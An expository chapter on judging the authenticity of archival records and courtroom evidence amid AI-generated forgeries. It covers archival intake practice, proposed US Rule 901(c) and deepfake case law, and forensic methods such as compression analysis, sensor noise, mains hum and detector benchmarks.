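She starts with a disk image, a bit-by-bit copy of the whole disk. GWU Libraries' *Best Practices for Born-Digital Accessioning* includes one even in its most basic workflow. The image preserves traces that an ordinary copy would lose. Duranti warns that it also captures passwords and deleted files, and considers taking such copies unethical. The archivist should therefore explain this to the nephew, get his written consent and restrict access to the image.

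The presumption of authenticity is very weak here because the uncle kept no register and had no access rules, and the nephew had the computer to himself for a year. The computer's dates for the letters don't help much either. The archivist therefore has to rely on verification, and she can compare the letters with three things: the uncle's undisputed letters, the council's file of incoming mail, and a complete backup that the uncle left with his sister in 2021. The table shows the results for five of the letters. Its second column gives information that the archivist doesn't have.

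| Letter | How it came about | Usual form? | In council's file? | On 2021 backup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the council about a culvert, 2014 | Uncle typed and sent it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To a friend about a holiday, 2018 | Uncle typed and sent it | Yes | No | Yes |
| To the council, predicting the flood, dated 2015 | Nephew generated it in 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| To the council about pumps, 2024 | ChatGPT wrote it, uncle approved and sent it | Yes | Yes | No |
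| Angry complaint, 2023 | Uncle typed it and never sent it | Yes | No | No |

The form does not distinguish forged letters from genuine ones here, because the nephew gave the chatbot twenty real letters to imitate. It would have exposed a less careful forger who didn't know that the uncle always put the council's reference number above the greeting.

The letter predicting the flood lacks the expected links to other records. If it were genuine, it should be both in the council's file and on the backup, but it is in neither. Either absence alone could be an accident, since councils lose letters and the uncle might have saved this one somewhere else for a time. Both together, for a letter that makes the uncle seem to have foreseen the flood, are good grounds for refusing to vouch for it. But if the nephew had dated the letter 2023 and presented it as an unsent draft, it would have the same results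 as the angry complaint, which is genuine, and the archivist could not tell them apart by archival means.

The letter about pumps passes every test that applies to it, and it should, because it is what it claims to be, a letter the uncle sent to the council in 2024. The results would be the same if he had written every word himself. Duranti notes in 2025 lecture slides that under existing frameworks an AI system is not the author responsible for a document, so in archival terms the author is the uncle. A historian of the flood defences may not care who chose the words, but one studying the uncle's prose style will. That historian's best evidence may be a saved chat or an earlier draft, if the disk holds one.

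The culvert and holiday letters were on the 2021 backup, so they predate ChatGPT, and the archivist needs no opinion on the prose.

### Portraits without an archive

In 2025 the Auschwitz Memorial condemned social media pages that posted AI-generated portraits of supposed victims. Some portraits accompanied the names and stories of real people, and others showed people who seem never to have existed. The Memorial objected that such inventions distort history and disrespect the dead.

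A genuine prisoner photograph has a great deal of context. The camp's photographic service took registration pictures in a fixed form, with three poses and a board showing the prisoner's number. Nearly 39,000 of them survive because, in January 1945, prisoners disobeyed an order to burn them. The prisoner number links a photograph to other camp documents, such as transport lists and death records. Family photographs have a different kind of context, usually a relative who gave them to a museum and could identify the people in them.

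The generated portraits had no record of a collection, donor or prisoner number, so anyone who asked for these details would have got no answer. This test requires no skill in image analysis, and it will still work when generated faces have no visible flaws. But it only works if someone asks, and people scrolling through a social media feed seldom do.

The test has two weaknesses. If a page put a false face next to a real victim's name, a reader who looked up the name would have found a real person and might have trusted the picture more, so the name and the portrait need separate checks. Missing records are also weak evidence, particularly at Auschwitz, where the SS killed most deported Jews without registering or photographing them and destroyed many documents before leaving. An archivist can therefore reject a portrait that nobody can account for, but can't conclude from an empty search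 that a named child never lived.

### Guidance from 2026

Archives have begun to adapt their intake procedures. The Trust in Archives Initiative, a coalition of audiovisual archivists, producers, technologists and rights holders, issued the first version of its *AI Toolkit for Archives* in April 2026. The toolkit includes due diligence questions about authenticity, user stories, and a taxonomy for describing AI-generated and AI-altered material. Bedoya Huerta (2026), in *Practical tools for informed AI choices in audiovisual archives*, explains that the questions concern provenance and can be put to depositors or applied to material already in the collection, and that the initiative wants smaller archives to be able to use them before expensive technology is widely available.

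In the nephew's case, an archivist might ask where he found the disk, who else had used the computer since his uncle died, whether anyone had run the pictures through an AI enhancer, and whether relatives had older copies. A dishonest donor can lie, but signed, written answers are still useful because someone can later check them against the sister's account or the disk. The questions probably help most with honest donors, who may not think it worth mentioning that they "cleaned up" a blurred face.

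Murray and Sternfeld's paper, which the Library of Congress announced in April 2026, calls on libraries, archives and museums to do research, form partnerships, press industry, and share their results openly. Murray and Sternfeld raise practical cases, such as a photojournalist's donation or a set of chatbot transcripts that show how an author worked, but they leave the tests for others to develop. They also say that an archive's assurance of an item's authenticity doesn't extend to the truth of its contents, which they leave to researchers to judge.

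FADGI, a group of US federal agencies, released a draft of *TCR4CAP* (2026) for public comment on 26 August. It sets out a more detailed framework, with graded criteria for assessing and documenting authenticity and provenance. FADGI says people typically infer authenticity from internal and external evidence, which is close to Duranti's view that the authenticity of digital material is always an inference.

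### Does unbroken custody guarantee authenticity?

Hilary Jenkinson, the British archivist whose manual shaped the profession in the early twentieth century, thought archives had an authenticity that other documents lack. He reasoned that officials made them to get their work done, not to persuade historians, and passed them to successors who had no reason to tamper with them. Murray and Sternfeld quote Jenkinson's claim that archives are therefore "free from the suspicion" of tampering. If this is right, a reader can rely on a record because of who has kept it, without examining it.

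Duranti defends a version of this view. "If I trust the custodian(s) over time, I trust the record," she says. She argues that a society can't function if people have to examine every record before they use it. But she accepts that custody alone isn't enough for digital records, because the software that stores and displays them can change them even when the custodian does nothing wrong. MacNeil reports that the InterPARES researchers therefore replaced the chain of custody with a "chain of preservation", which also covers storing, retrieving and displaying a record.

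Others reject the idea of a guarantee. In a 2007 article, MacNeil and Bonnie Mak argued that what counts as authentic depends on the purposes and conventions of those who judge it. Yeo argued in 2013 that archivists can supply information about context but can't make records trustworthy for readers, who decide for themselves according to their own needs and tolerance for risk. A family historian may accept a copy that a court would refuse.

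The disagreement is partly about whether archivists or readers should judge a record's authenticity. Guarantees from archivists save readers time but make them depend on people they can't check. Readers who judge for themselves need the evidence, and many of them won't look at it. There is also a danger that people will use the idea that "trust is a judgement" as an excuse to dismiss any inconvenient document, which is easier now that anyone can call a real recording AI-generated. Yeo did not encourage this in his 2024 lecture. He said that deep-fakes are forgeries in the traditional language of archivists, and that the profession shouldn't dismiss deceit lightly.

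Unbroken custody seems best treated as strong evidence only that nobody has altered an item since the custodian received it. Custody covers nearly the whole life of council minutes that went straight from the clerk's system to the archive. It covers the uncle's disk only from July 2026, and everything the archivist needs to know happened before then. Easy forgery makes custody more useful where it exists, but a growing share of the material offered to archives will come from private computers and phones, where unbroken custody is rare.

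### A fake in good custody

An archive can also preserve a fake perfectly. Gilliland-Swetland (2002) notes that records can be called authentic in the sense that they are the ones the archive received, with no undocumented change since. A letter the nephew generated in 2026 would meet that definition as long as the archive did its job. By 2076, its long, clean log might make it more convincing to readers than it was when it arrived. The Donation of Constantine gained authority in much the same way, as church lawyers copied it into their collections for centuries.

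Archivists are sometimes right to keep a fake. If a company pays a fake AI-generated invoice, the invoice belongs in its files because it shows what the company received and acted on. Duranti makes the general point that a record can be a forgery by its form and still be authentic with respect to the creator who relied on it. Discarding the invoice would destroy evidence of the fraud, but the archivist must not catalogue it as a bill from the supplier it names.

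The best time to look for a fake is before the item enters the collection, while the donor is still available, and perhaps also relatives, old devices and officials who remember the correspondence. *Pre-Custodial Considerations*, a chapter of guidance on accessioning, describes this as a vulnerable period in which "crucial information and connections can be lost". An archivist who accepts an item despite doubts should record the doubts and her reasons in the log, because the people who could have answered her questions may be dead by the time a reader raises them.

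## Chain of custody in court

A judge has to decide whether a jury may see an item while the two sides argue about where it came from, whereas an archivist who doubts a letter can accept it, note the doubts and leave the question to later readers. A good custody record can settle much of the argument in court.

When police seize a phone, the officer starts a custody log with the phone's make and serial number, the place and time, her name and the number on the sealed bag. Every later entry records who handed the phone over, who received it, when and why. An examiner who copies the contents adds the tool she used and the hash of the copy, so that others can check whether they have the same data.

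Suppose the log shows that the phone left the evidence room on 5 March and came back on 8 March, but not who had it. Somebody could have added or deleted a video in those three days, though the gap alone doesn't show that anybody did. If the examiner made and hashed her copy on 4 March, the gap hardly matters, because the prosecution can rely on the copy. If she made it on 9 March, the prosecution needs other evidence of what was on the phone before the gap, such as the records of the service that carried the video. US judges usually admit an item despite a gap and let the jury decide how much it matters. They exclude it when the record is so poor that no reasonable juror could find that it is the same item.

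Judges have traditionally been strictest about custody for things that look alike, such as bags of white powder, because only the paperwork connects the bag in court to the one found in the defendant's car. Video files have the same problem, since an altered file may look exactly like the original.

Many files in civil and family cases have no custody log, because a party produces a picture from a phone. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the US federal evidence rules, has collected advice for judges dealing with such files. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute suggest asking where the item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what else supports it. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner, would examine the phone itself. A real photograph is stored there among thousands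 of others, and the operating system records when each file appeared and which app created it. If someone produces a screenshot of a threatening message and the phone's message database doesn't contain that message, the screenshot is probably a fake. Daniel admits that anyone can defeat this method by photographing an AI image on a monitor, because the phone will store the result as a new, genuine photo.

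### The low bar in Rule 901

In federal court, Rule 901 sets the test for authenticity. The party offering an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. The judge decides only whether the evidence meets that test. If it does, the jury hears both sides and decides whether the item is genuine.

The rule gives examples of sufficient evidence, including a witness who was there, someone who recognises a voice, and distinctive details in the item. Such evidence is easy to supply. Suppose the flooded town were in the United States and the nephew offered his photograph in a federal lawsuit over its flood defences. If the uncle's sister testified that he had shown her the picture on his phone that week, the judge would almost certainly admit it. The town could then call an expert to tell the jury that it was AI-generated.

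In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 case in Virginia, one party offered a recording of a phone call and the other said it was a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness knew the defendant's voice. Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who does the committee's research and drafting as its reporter, thinks this standard is too low for such a dispute, since a cloned voice can fool people who know the real one.

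### Certification by hash

Since December 2017, a party has been able to prove that a digital copy is exact without calling a witness. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person compares the hashes of the copy and the source and signs a certificate that they match. The other side receives notice and a chance to inspect the copy and the certificate. Rule 902(13) allows a similar certificate for records produced by an electronic system, such as a server log. Both rules save the cost of a witness on a point that the parties seldom dispute.

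Like a time stamp, a certificate of this kind doesn't show that the source file is genuine. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Judge Furman (2026), similarly writes that a certificate under Rule 902(13) doesn't show that a machine's output is reliable.

### Draft Rule 901(c), step by step

The committee has worked on deepfakes since 2023. Its working draft of a new Rule 901(c) would apply when one party claims that generative AI fabricated an item, and it has four steps:

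1. The challenger tells the other side, in reasonable time before the trial, that it will present evidence of fabrication. The judge can excuse late notice, for example if the doubt arose only after the trial began.
2. The challenger presents evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. Merely calling it a deepfake is not enough.
3. If the challenger fails, the ordinary Rule 901 test applies. If it succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.
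4. If the proponent fails, the jury doesn't see the item. If it succeeds, the challenger can still argue to the jury that the item is fake.

The second step uses the same low standard that the proponent has to meet today, so both parties can meet it at once. The uncle's sister remembers the photograph, and the town shows that the oldest file dates from June 2026 and that the nephew's laptop has an image generator on it. A reasonable juror could believe either side. The jury would see the picture under the present rule, but under the draft the judge would have to decide which account is more likely, and would have to exclude the picture if the evidence seemed evenly balanced.

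The sister's memory would probably not be enough at that point. According to the draft's explanatory note, a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because she may sincerely believe a deepfake is real. The nephew would need stronger evidence, such as the 2016 email that still carries the provider's signature.

The higher standard would also apply to items that currently need no witness, including newspapers and files with a Rule 902 certificate. But it covers only fabrication by generative AI. The committee chose the narrower term partly on the advice of the law professor Rebecca Delfino, who feared that lawyers would otherwise attack security footage merely because software had sharpened it. A picture faked by hand in Photoshop would stay under the lower standard, although the court may be unable to tell which tool the forger used. Capra accepts that the draft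 may cover too little, but replies that ordinary detection tools are more likely to catch the older kinds of fake.

### Eight grounds for a challenge

How much the rule would change depends on what counts as enough evidence in the second step. In a memo of 15 September 2026, Capra proposed adding to the note a list of facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports eight:

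- missing or anomalous metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression artifacts
- a derived copy in place of the native file
- gaps in custody that gave someone an opportunity to tamper
- glitches in the sound or its synchronisation with the picture
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

As Brinsa notes, at most two of these (the edits or artifacts, and the glitches) concern what anyone can see or hear in the item. The rest concern the file's records, the people who had it and the world outside it. That fits with the pessimism that OpenAI and Meta staff expressed to the committee in October about detecting fakes from the content alone.

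Many genuine items would match several entries on the list. Suppose the flood photograph passed through a chat app, so that it has lost its metadata and is no longer the native file, and nobody can document where it was for ten years. Three of the eight facts would then count against an honest nephew, and a fourth might if he uses a chatbot at work. The draft requires evidence that supports a finding of fabrication, but a judge who ticks off the list mechanically could allow challenges to many genuine family photographs. Independent evidence that contradicts the item seems by far the strongest entry, because ordinary handling doesn't produce it.

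Challengers may also want to rely on a detector's score. If an expert witness uses one, Rule 702 requires the expert's methods to be reliable, but that rule doesn't clearly apply to a witness who only ran the detector. Draft Rule 707 would cover such cases by requiring the party that offers AI output to show that it is reliable, ordinarily through an expert. The draft note suggests asking whether anyone has validated the system in conditions like those of the case. In May, Furman and colleagues on the committee decided not to move that draft forward yet either. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, raised a further concern in connection with the October meeting. Its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* raises the question of whether opponents can properly test such evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine.

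### How judges have handled the claims

*Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, was an easy case because the fakes were poor. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared two suspect videos of a witness with a genuine video of the same woman, all submitted by the plaintiffs. In the suspect videos, the accent, pauses and gestures were different, the voice was flat, and the mouth didn't match the words. The metadata of one video listed the camera as an iPhone 6, but the plaintiffs' account required features first available on the iPhone 15. A doorbell-camera picture showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

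In 2025 Judge Kolakowski dismissed the case as a sanction. She remained suspicious of other exhibits, but said the court lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them. Capra calls the fabricated exhibit one of the worst deepfakes ever, which seems fair. The phone model in the metadata helped expose it only because nobody had changed that field.

In *Matter of M.S.* (February 2026), New York's highest court held by four votes to three that nobody had properly authenticated videos a family court had received. The videos appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The majority noted that a party who had held the videos had technical skills. It gave little weight to the videos showing the same furniture as the real home, because forgers commonly start from real pictures of a place and alter only what they need.

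Judge Madeline Singas, dissenting, argued that any litigant could now allege a deepfake without evidence and force the other side to hire an expert. She pointed to the federal draft as a better approach. Judge Shirley Troutman, also dissenting, asked how anyone could authenticate a video if circumstantial evidence were no longer enough. The majority seems right about the furniture, which raises the same problem as the third step of the town hall, since a forger could have read about that step online. But a match is still some evidence, and technical skill is a weak reason to suspect a particular person, since many people now have enough of it. The dissenters' fears about cost are serious in family courts, where people often have no lawyer, let alone a video expert.

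The Iowa Court of Appeals reached the opposite result in *State v. Amyda*, also in 2026. The defendant in a sexual abuse case said before and throughout his trial that a video of the act might be a deepfake. He offered no evidence for this, and the court saw nothing in the video to suggest it, so it upheld the decision to admit the video on circumstantial evidence. Capra notes that the draft would have produced the same result. He adds that if Amyda had brought real evidence of fabrication, the prosecution would still have needed to meet only the low standard of Rule 901 under the current rules, which it had already met.

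Some courts spend a lot of effort on weak claims. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man who sued a Las Vegas casino after an altercation with its security staff said that someone had inserted speech into the footage, citing a jolt lasting 2.44 seconds. A police systems administrator declared that the department couldn't add footage, a forensic analyst vouched for the casino's files, and the judge watched the video before rejecting the claim. In a California wiretap case, by contrast, the judge refused to let the defendant inspect the recording equipment but allowed him to tell the jury that the recordings were fabricated.

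### An indictment in Texas

A confidential informant in Texas gave the US government false audiovisual evidence, and a grand jury indicted an innocent person. Prosecutors later dropped the case without giving a reason on the docket. The fabrication was revealed in open court in January 2026, when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Brinsa points out that nobody has established that generative AI produced the material. The case still shows that fabricated evidence can contribute to an indictment before any judge has ruled on it.

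A faultless evidence log would not have helped the person who was indicted, because the material was already fabricated when the informant handed it over. Investigators would have had to ask for the device that made the recording, or for someone else who was there.

### Fifteen judges out of 931

The committee learned of the Texas case through a survey. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, wrote to all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and to the judges of two specialised courts, and 931 of them (45%) responded. Fifteen said that a litigant had challenged a picture, video or recording as a deepfake, 914 said none had, and two didn't answer. Of the fifteen, ten had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28.

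The researchers could trace only four of the cases. One was the Texas case, and another turned out to concern a zoomed-in clip of a genuine video. In a third, the expert report came too late for the judge to consider. The docket of the fourth contained no dispute about evidence. None of the four produced a written ruling on whether a challenged item was a deepfake.

The figure of fifteen includes challenges to genuine recordings and misses every fake that nobody questioned, so it can't serve as a count of fakes. It also leaves out the state courts, which hear nearly all family cases. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice to produce a threatening message, and that any judge would sign the restraining order. Judge Erica Yew of California, who believes that fakes are much more common than public reports suggest, said she knew of no place where courts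 could record them. Neither judge has numbers, and nobody else is likely to have them without such a register.

In the survey, 82% of the 905 judges who had never handled a challenge said they would require the challenger to show something first. Of the 17 judges who answered a question about what they had done, eight had required it and nine had not. Among judges without experience, 55% wanted to amend the authenticity rules, compared with five of the 15 who had handled a challenge. Fifteen judges are too few to support much of a conclusion, but their answers don't suggest that experienced judges strongly want a new rule.

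### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend, a term coined by the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, is the benefit a party gains by calling genuine evidence fake. As people learn how good fakes have become, the denial grows more believable, even without supporting evidence. Amyda's lawyers made this argument to the jury and it failed. It will not always fail, and in a criminal trial the defence needs only a reasonable doubt.

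The second step of draft Rule 901(c) would keep an unsupported claim from delaying the decision to admit an item. It would not stop a lawyer from telling the jury that nobody can trust video any more. To prevent such arguments, the draft note relies on powers judges already have. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily people can fake text messages, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge in New York overturned a judgment for the defence after its lawyer told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

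Yew worries that courts could begin to expect a defendant to prove that a video is fake, without anyone having decided to shift the burden of proof. This would be a danger for real victims of deepfakes, who may have no evidence except their own word. A court determined to stop liars from dismissing real videos as fake may treat these victims as liars too.

### Does the law need a new rule?

Capra's main argument for the draft is that the present rule's standard of proof sends nearly every item to the jury, even when a challenger has good evidence of fabrication. He thinks judges, who see such disputes repeatedly, will be better at spotting fakes than jurors, who see one. He also cites the New York decision as a sign that courts are unsure who should prove what. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, warned that someone could alter surveillance footage to place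 an innocent person at a crime scene.

Ed Cheng, a law professor, thinks the existing rules will cope because, if convincing fakes become common, jurors will trust recordings less and look instead to the witness who vouches for them, much as they do with any other testimony. Courts have no special rule for eyewitness identification, which is also less reliable than most people believe. Capra answers that jurors may be fooled for many years before they adjust, and that general distrust would discredit real recordings as much as fake ones. Jonathan Mayer, formerly chief AI officer of the US Justice Department, said that officials there had generally found existing law sufficient, but that this could change quickly.

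Brinsa raises a different objection to relying on an item's history, which is that someone usually controls the records. A company with a good records system can document every file. A tenant with a voicemail on an old phone may depend on a platform that has deleted its logs or won't release them. The third step of the draft would be hardest on such people, and the committee's case for a higher standard has to be weighed against the genuine evidence that standard would exclude.

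The draft's requirement that a challenge have some support is less needed, because most judges say they would already demand it and the Iowa court did so without a new rule. No existing rule supplies the draft's higher standard, so that half would change more, in both directions.

The committee has repeatedly put off a decision. In 2025 it kept the draft in reserve so that it could act quickly if problems arose, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. In May 2026 it concluded that an amendment was not warranted for now, because courts had seen so few cases, and it asked for the views of technical experts. Those experts spoke at its meeting in Boston on 15 October. Five days later, Brinsa described the draft as a working text that the committee had not approved. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials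 as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence, amid worries about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI.

A rule held in reserve would still take years to adopt. Capra calculated that if the committee had released the draft for public comment in May 2026, the rule could have taken effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest. A one-year delay would presumably push that to the end of 2029.

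### England and Wales

In the civil courts of England and Wales, by contrast, a party that receives a document (including a photograph or recording) from the other side counts as accepting that it is authentic unless it serves a notice asking the other side to prove it at trial. The deadline is the last date for serving witness statements or seven days after disclosure, whichever is later. The notice is a short form that needs no supporting evidence, whereas draft Rule 901(c) would require the challenger to present evidence of fabrication first. A party that wants to accuse the other side of forgery has to make the allegation openly in its written case.

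English criminal courts have long considered a recording's history. In *R v Robson* (1972), the judge required evidence of where the tape recordings had come from and what had happened to them before they reached court. This evidence only had to make a prima facie case that the tapes were the originals, which is close to the standard in US Federal Rule of Evidence 901.

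## Examining images, audio and video

When nobody can document an item's history, an examiner can look for traces of that history in the file. The order of the tests matters because early results show which later ones to trust. She first works out which software saved the file and how many times. Next she looks for traces of a real recording, such as camera sensor noise. She runs AI detectors last, because a score means little until she knows whether a chat app has shrunk the picture. Seeing a score of "97% AI" first might also make her suspicious of ordinary details, such as shadows.

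### File structure and compression

A JPEG file begins with a header that holds camera data, often a small preview, and the tables needed to decode the image. Cameras, editing programs and chat apps arrange this header differently, so the examiner can compare it with files known to come from the same phone model. If the nephew says his file came straight off a 2016 phone but the header is one that a chat app writes, his account is wrong, though he may be honestly mistaken. Some image generators also write the user's prompt into the file as plain text, which can quickly settle the question. Anyone can delete or change that text, or the kind of camera model entry that helped to expose the videos in *Mendones*.

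Compression leaves a trace in the picture itself. JPEG software divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and turns each block into 64 numbers that describe how the brightness or colour varies across it. To save space, it divides each number by a step size and rounds the result. Suppose the step for one of the 64 numbers is 5. When the file is opened, that number is always a multiple of 5. If someone saves the picture again with a step of 3, the software turns 5 into 6, 10 into 9, 20 into 21 and 25 into 24. The new file contains multiples of 3, but 3, 12, 18 and 27 never occur. An examiner who finds those gaps knows that the picture has been compressed at least twice. If the gaps are missing in only one area, somebody may have pasted or repainted that area.

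Double compression is not suspicious by itself, since nearly every picture sent through a chat app has it. A forger who sends an AI image through the same app gets the same header and the same gaps in the coefficient histogram as an honest sender. The test is therefore mainly useful for checking whether the file's history matches the account given of it. It needs the file as the last program saved it, because resizing moves the picture off the old grid of blocks, strong recompression can hide the gaps, and a screenshot is a new file with its own history.

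Audio and video files have similar traces, since editing software usually orders the parts of a file differently from the phone that recorded it. A trimmed recording may show the editor's layout even if every word in it is real.

### Sensor noise

A camera sensor has millions of light-sensitive cells, and small manufacturing differences make some respond slightly more strongly than others. The resulting pattern is far too faint to see, but it is in every picture the camera takes and changes little over the years. Jan Lukáš, Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan showed in 2006 that it can link a picture to a particular camera. In its usual modern form, the test has three steps:

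1. Software smooths the disputed picture I with a noise filter F and subtracts the result from the original. What is left is the noise residual, W = I − F(I), which contains the sensor's pattern, random noise and some leftover detail.
2. The examiner does the same with about 50 pictures known to come from the camera, ideally of something plain such as a cloudy sky. She combines them, pixel by pixel, into a reference pattern: K = (W₁I₁ + … + W₅₀I₅₀) / (I₁² + … + I₅₀²). The random noise largely averages out and the sensor's pattern remains.
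3. The pattern is stronger in bright areas, so she multiplies K by the disputed picture to get X = I × K, and correlates X with the residual: ρ = Σ(W − W̄)(X − X̄) / √[Σ(W − W̄)² · Σ(X − X̄)²]. The sums run over all pixels, and W̄ and X̄ are averages.

Even a true match gives a correlation close to zero, because most of the residual is random. The test works because there are so many pixels. For a 12-megapixel picture from some other camera, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.0003 (1/√12,000,000). A value of 0.02 is nearly 70 times as large. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so examiners compare the correlation with the values they get when they shift the pattern out of alignment.

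Goljan, Fridrich and Tomáš Filler tested the method in 2009 on more than a million Flickr pictures from 6,896 cameras. At a threshold that gave about 24 false matches per million comparisons, it identified the right camera for about 97.6% of pictures. The method is less reliable on newer phones. In 2021 Massimo Iuliani, Marco Fontani and Alessandro Piva compared over 240,000 pairs of images from 54 recent smartphone models and found that many Samsung, Xiaomi and Huawei phones falsely matched other phones of the same model. They suspected that the phones' image processing caused the false matches. An examiner who gets a match on a recent phone should therefore repeat the test with other phones of that model.

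The test needs a file close to the original and either the camera or a few dozen pictures from it. Even if the uncle's phone is dead, his sister's 2021 backup probably holds enough of his pictures to build the reference. Shrinking the picture, compressing it heavily or taking a screenshot can erase the pattern. Video is harder because compression is stronger and stabilisation software shifts each frame, so examiners have to combine many frames. A failed match is weak evidence, since the uncle may have borrowed a phone or the chat app may have destroyed the pattern.

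A match is strong evidence that the phone's sensor recorded the picture, but the phone may have been pointing at a monitor. Photographing a screen replaces any sensor noise in the displayed image with the phone's own. The examiner should look for signs of a screen, such as interference ripples from its pixel grid, reflections in the glass, or a scene in which everything is equally in focus. Someone with many pictures from a camera can also estimate its pattern and try to plant it in another image. The nephew had his uncle's computer to himself for a year, so she would have to take that possibility seriously. She can also run the correlation region by region. A match everywhere except in the flooded lower half of the frame would suggest that the water was added to a real photograph of the square.

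### Mains hum

A similar test for audio can also date the recording. Mains electricity alternates about 50 times a second in Europe and 60 times in North America, and it often leaves a faint hum in recordings made near wiring or appliances. The frequency varies by a few hundredths of a cycle per second as supply and demand change, in the same way across a connected grid. An examiner can therefore match the hum to a log of the grid's frequency to find when the recording was made. London's Metropolitan Police has kept such a log since 2005.

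The examiner filters out everything except a narrow band around the mains frequency or one of its multiples, measures the frequency every few seconds, and slides the curve along the log until it fits. A good fit gives the time of the recording. A sudden jump in the curve suggests somebody cut or joined the recording at that point. In a London trial of a gang accused of supplying weapons, the defence said the police had tampered with undercover recordings, and an examiner used the hum to show that the recordings were continuous.

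The length of the recording matters most. With one measurement every five seconds, a ten-minute recording gives 120 values, which will usually match a log in only one place. A 30-second voice message gives six, which may match thousands of places. The examiner also needs a log for the right grid and date. A recording made in a field may contain no hum, and phone calls and voice apps often strip out the low frequencies that carry it.

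Like sensor noise, the hum comes from the recording process, whatever the source of the sound. If someone plays a cloned voice through a loudspeaker in a kitchen and records it, the recording has a genuine hum that matches the date it was made. The test would still expose a false claim that the recording was made two years earlier.

### Shadows, reflections and perspective

Parallel lines in a scene, such as the edges of a straight row of shop fronts, meet at a single point in a photograph when extended far enough. If an examiner draws a line from the tip of each shadow in sunlight through the top of the object that cast it, those lines should also meet at one point, often far outside the frame. Lines that join objects to their reflections in still water should meet at one point too. An image generator learns what pictures look like, but nothing built into it enforces these rules, so its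 shadows can look right and still fail the test.

The test works without the original file or the camera. Resizing and compression leave the lines where they were. Even a photograph of the image on a flat screen is usable, because straight lines stay straight and lines that met at a point still do. But the test needs something to measure. The uncle's flood probably happened under cloud, so there may be no shadows, and ripples would distort the reflections. Wide-angle lenses bend lines, stitched panoramas can fail the test even when nobody meant to deceive, and an examiner who marks the points by hand can easily put them where she expects them.

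A clear geometric error is evidence of fabrication or editing, but correct geometry is weak evidence of authenticity. Ayush Sarkar and colleagues reported in 2024 that software given only information about lines, shadows and perspective could tell generated pictures from real ones, but they put "for now" in their title. The law firm Kennedys, in *86% fake*, also says that physical inconsistencies are becoming harder to find. A forger who edits a real photograph can also keep its correct perspective.

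### Detectors and reconstruction tests

Developers make a detector by training a neural network on many real and synthetic items until it can tell them apart. The network may learn any difference between the two groups, including irrelevant ones. If all the real pictures were JPEGs and all the synthetic ones were in another format, it could score perfectly by spotting compression. To reduce this danger, *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave every image the same resizing, compression and file format in its tests of detectors.

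Reconstruction tests measure how well an image generator can reproduce a given picture. Many generators work on a compact code for the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels. The examiner runs the disputed picture through the generator's encoder to get the code, decodes it, and compares the result with the original. A picture that came from that decoder should change little, while a photograph usually loses more detail. Other versions add noise to the picture and have the generator remove it.

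The reconstruction test works best with open-weight models, since only the company can run it directly on a model it keeps private. Resizing or recompressing an AI image moves it away from what the decoder would produce, so its result becomes more like a photograph's. Plain pictures, such as a clear sky, reconstruct well whatever their origin. DistilDIRE, which relies on this kind of reconstruction, scored an AUC of 0.99 on its developers' own test data but 0.52 on pictures people had shared online. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random fake above a random genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing.

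### Accuracy on media that people shared

The DistilDIRE result comes from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark was a turning point because the items came from real users, who had flagged them as suspicious on social media or sent them to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service for journalists that later opened to everyone. The benchmark contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024, in 52 languages. The average AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older academic tests.

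Commercial detectors did better. The best were 78% accurate on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. Of the pictures the image detector flagged, 99% were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The audio figure is probably too high, because Chandra and colleagues had used commercial audio detectors to help label some of the difficult clips.

After retraining on 60% of the collection, the best open-source tools came within three points of the best commercial ones on video and audio. The commercial tools' advantage may therefore come mostly from more recent training data. Even after retraining, audio tools were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, which people often add to fakes, and video tools did much worse when the altered part was not a face.

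Human analysts seemed to beat every tool. The head of the labelling team rechecked a tenth of the items and disagreed with the first label in 6.6% to 9% of cases, from which Chandra and colleagues infer that people are at least 90% accurate. Agreement between labellers is not quite the same as accuracy, however. The analysts also searched for the original source of each item and read fact-checkers' reports, while the tools had only the file. The comparison is therefore good evidence for looking beyond the file, but weaker evidence that people judge the file itself better than tools do.

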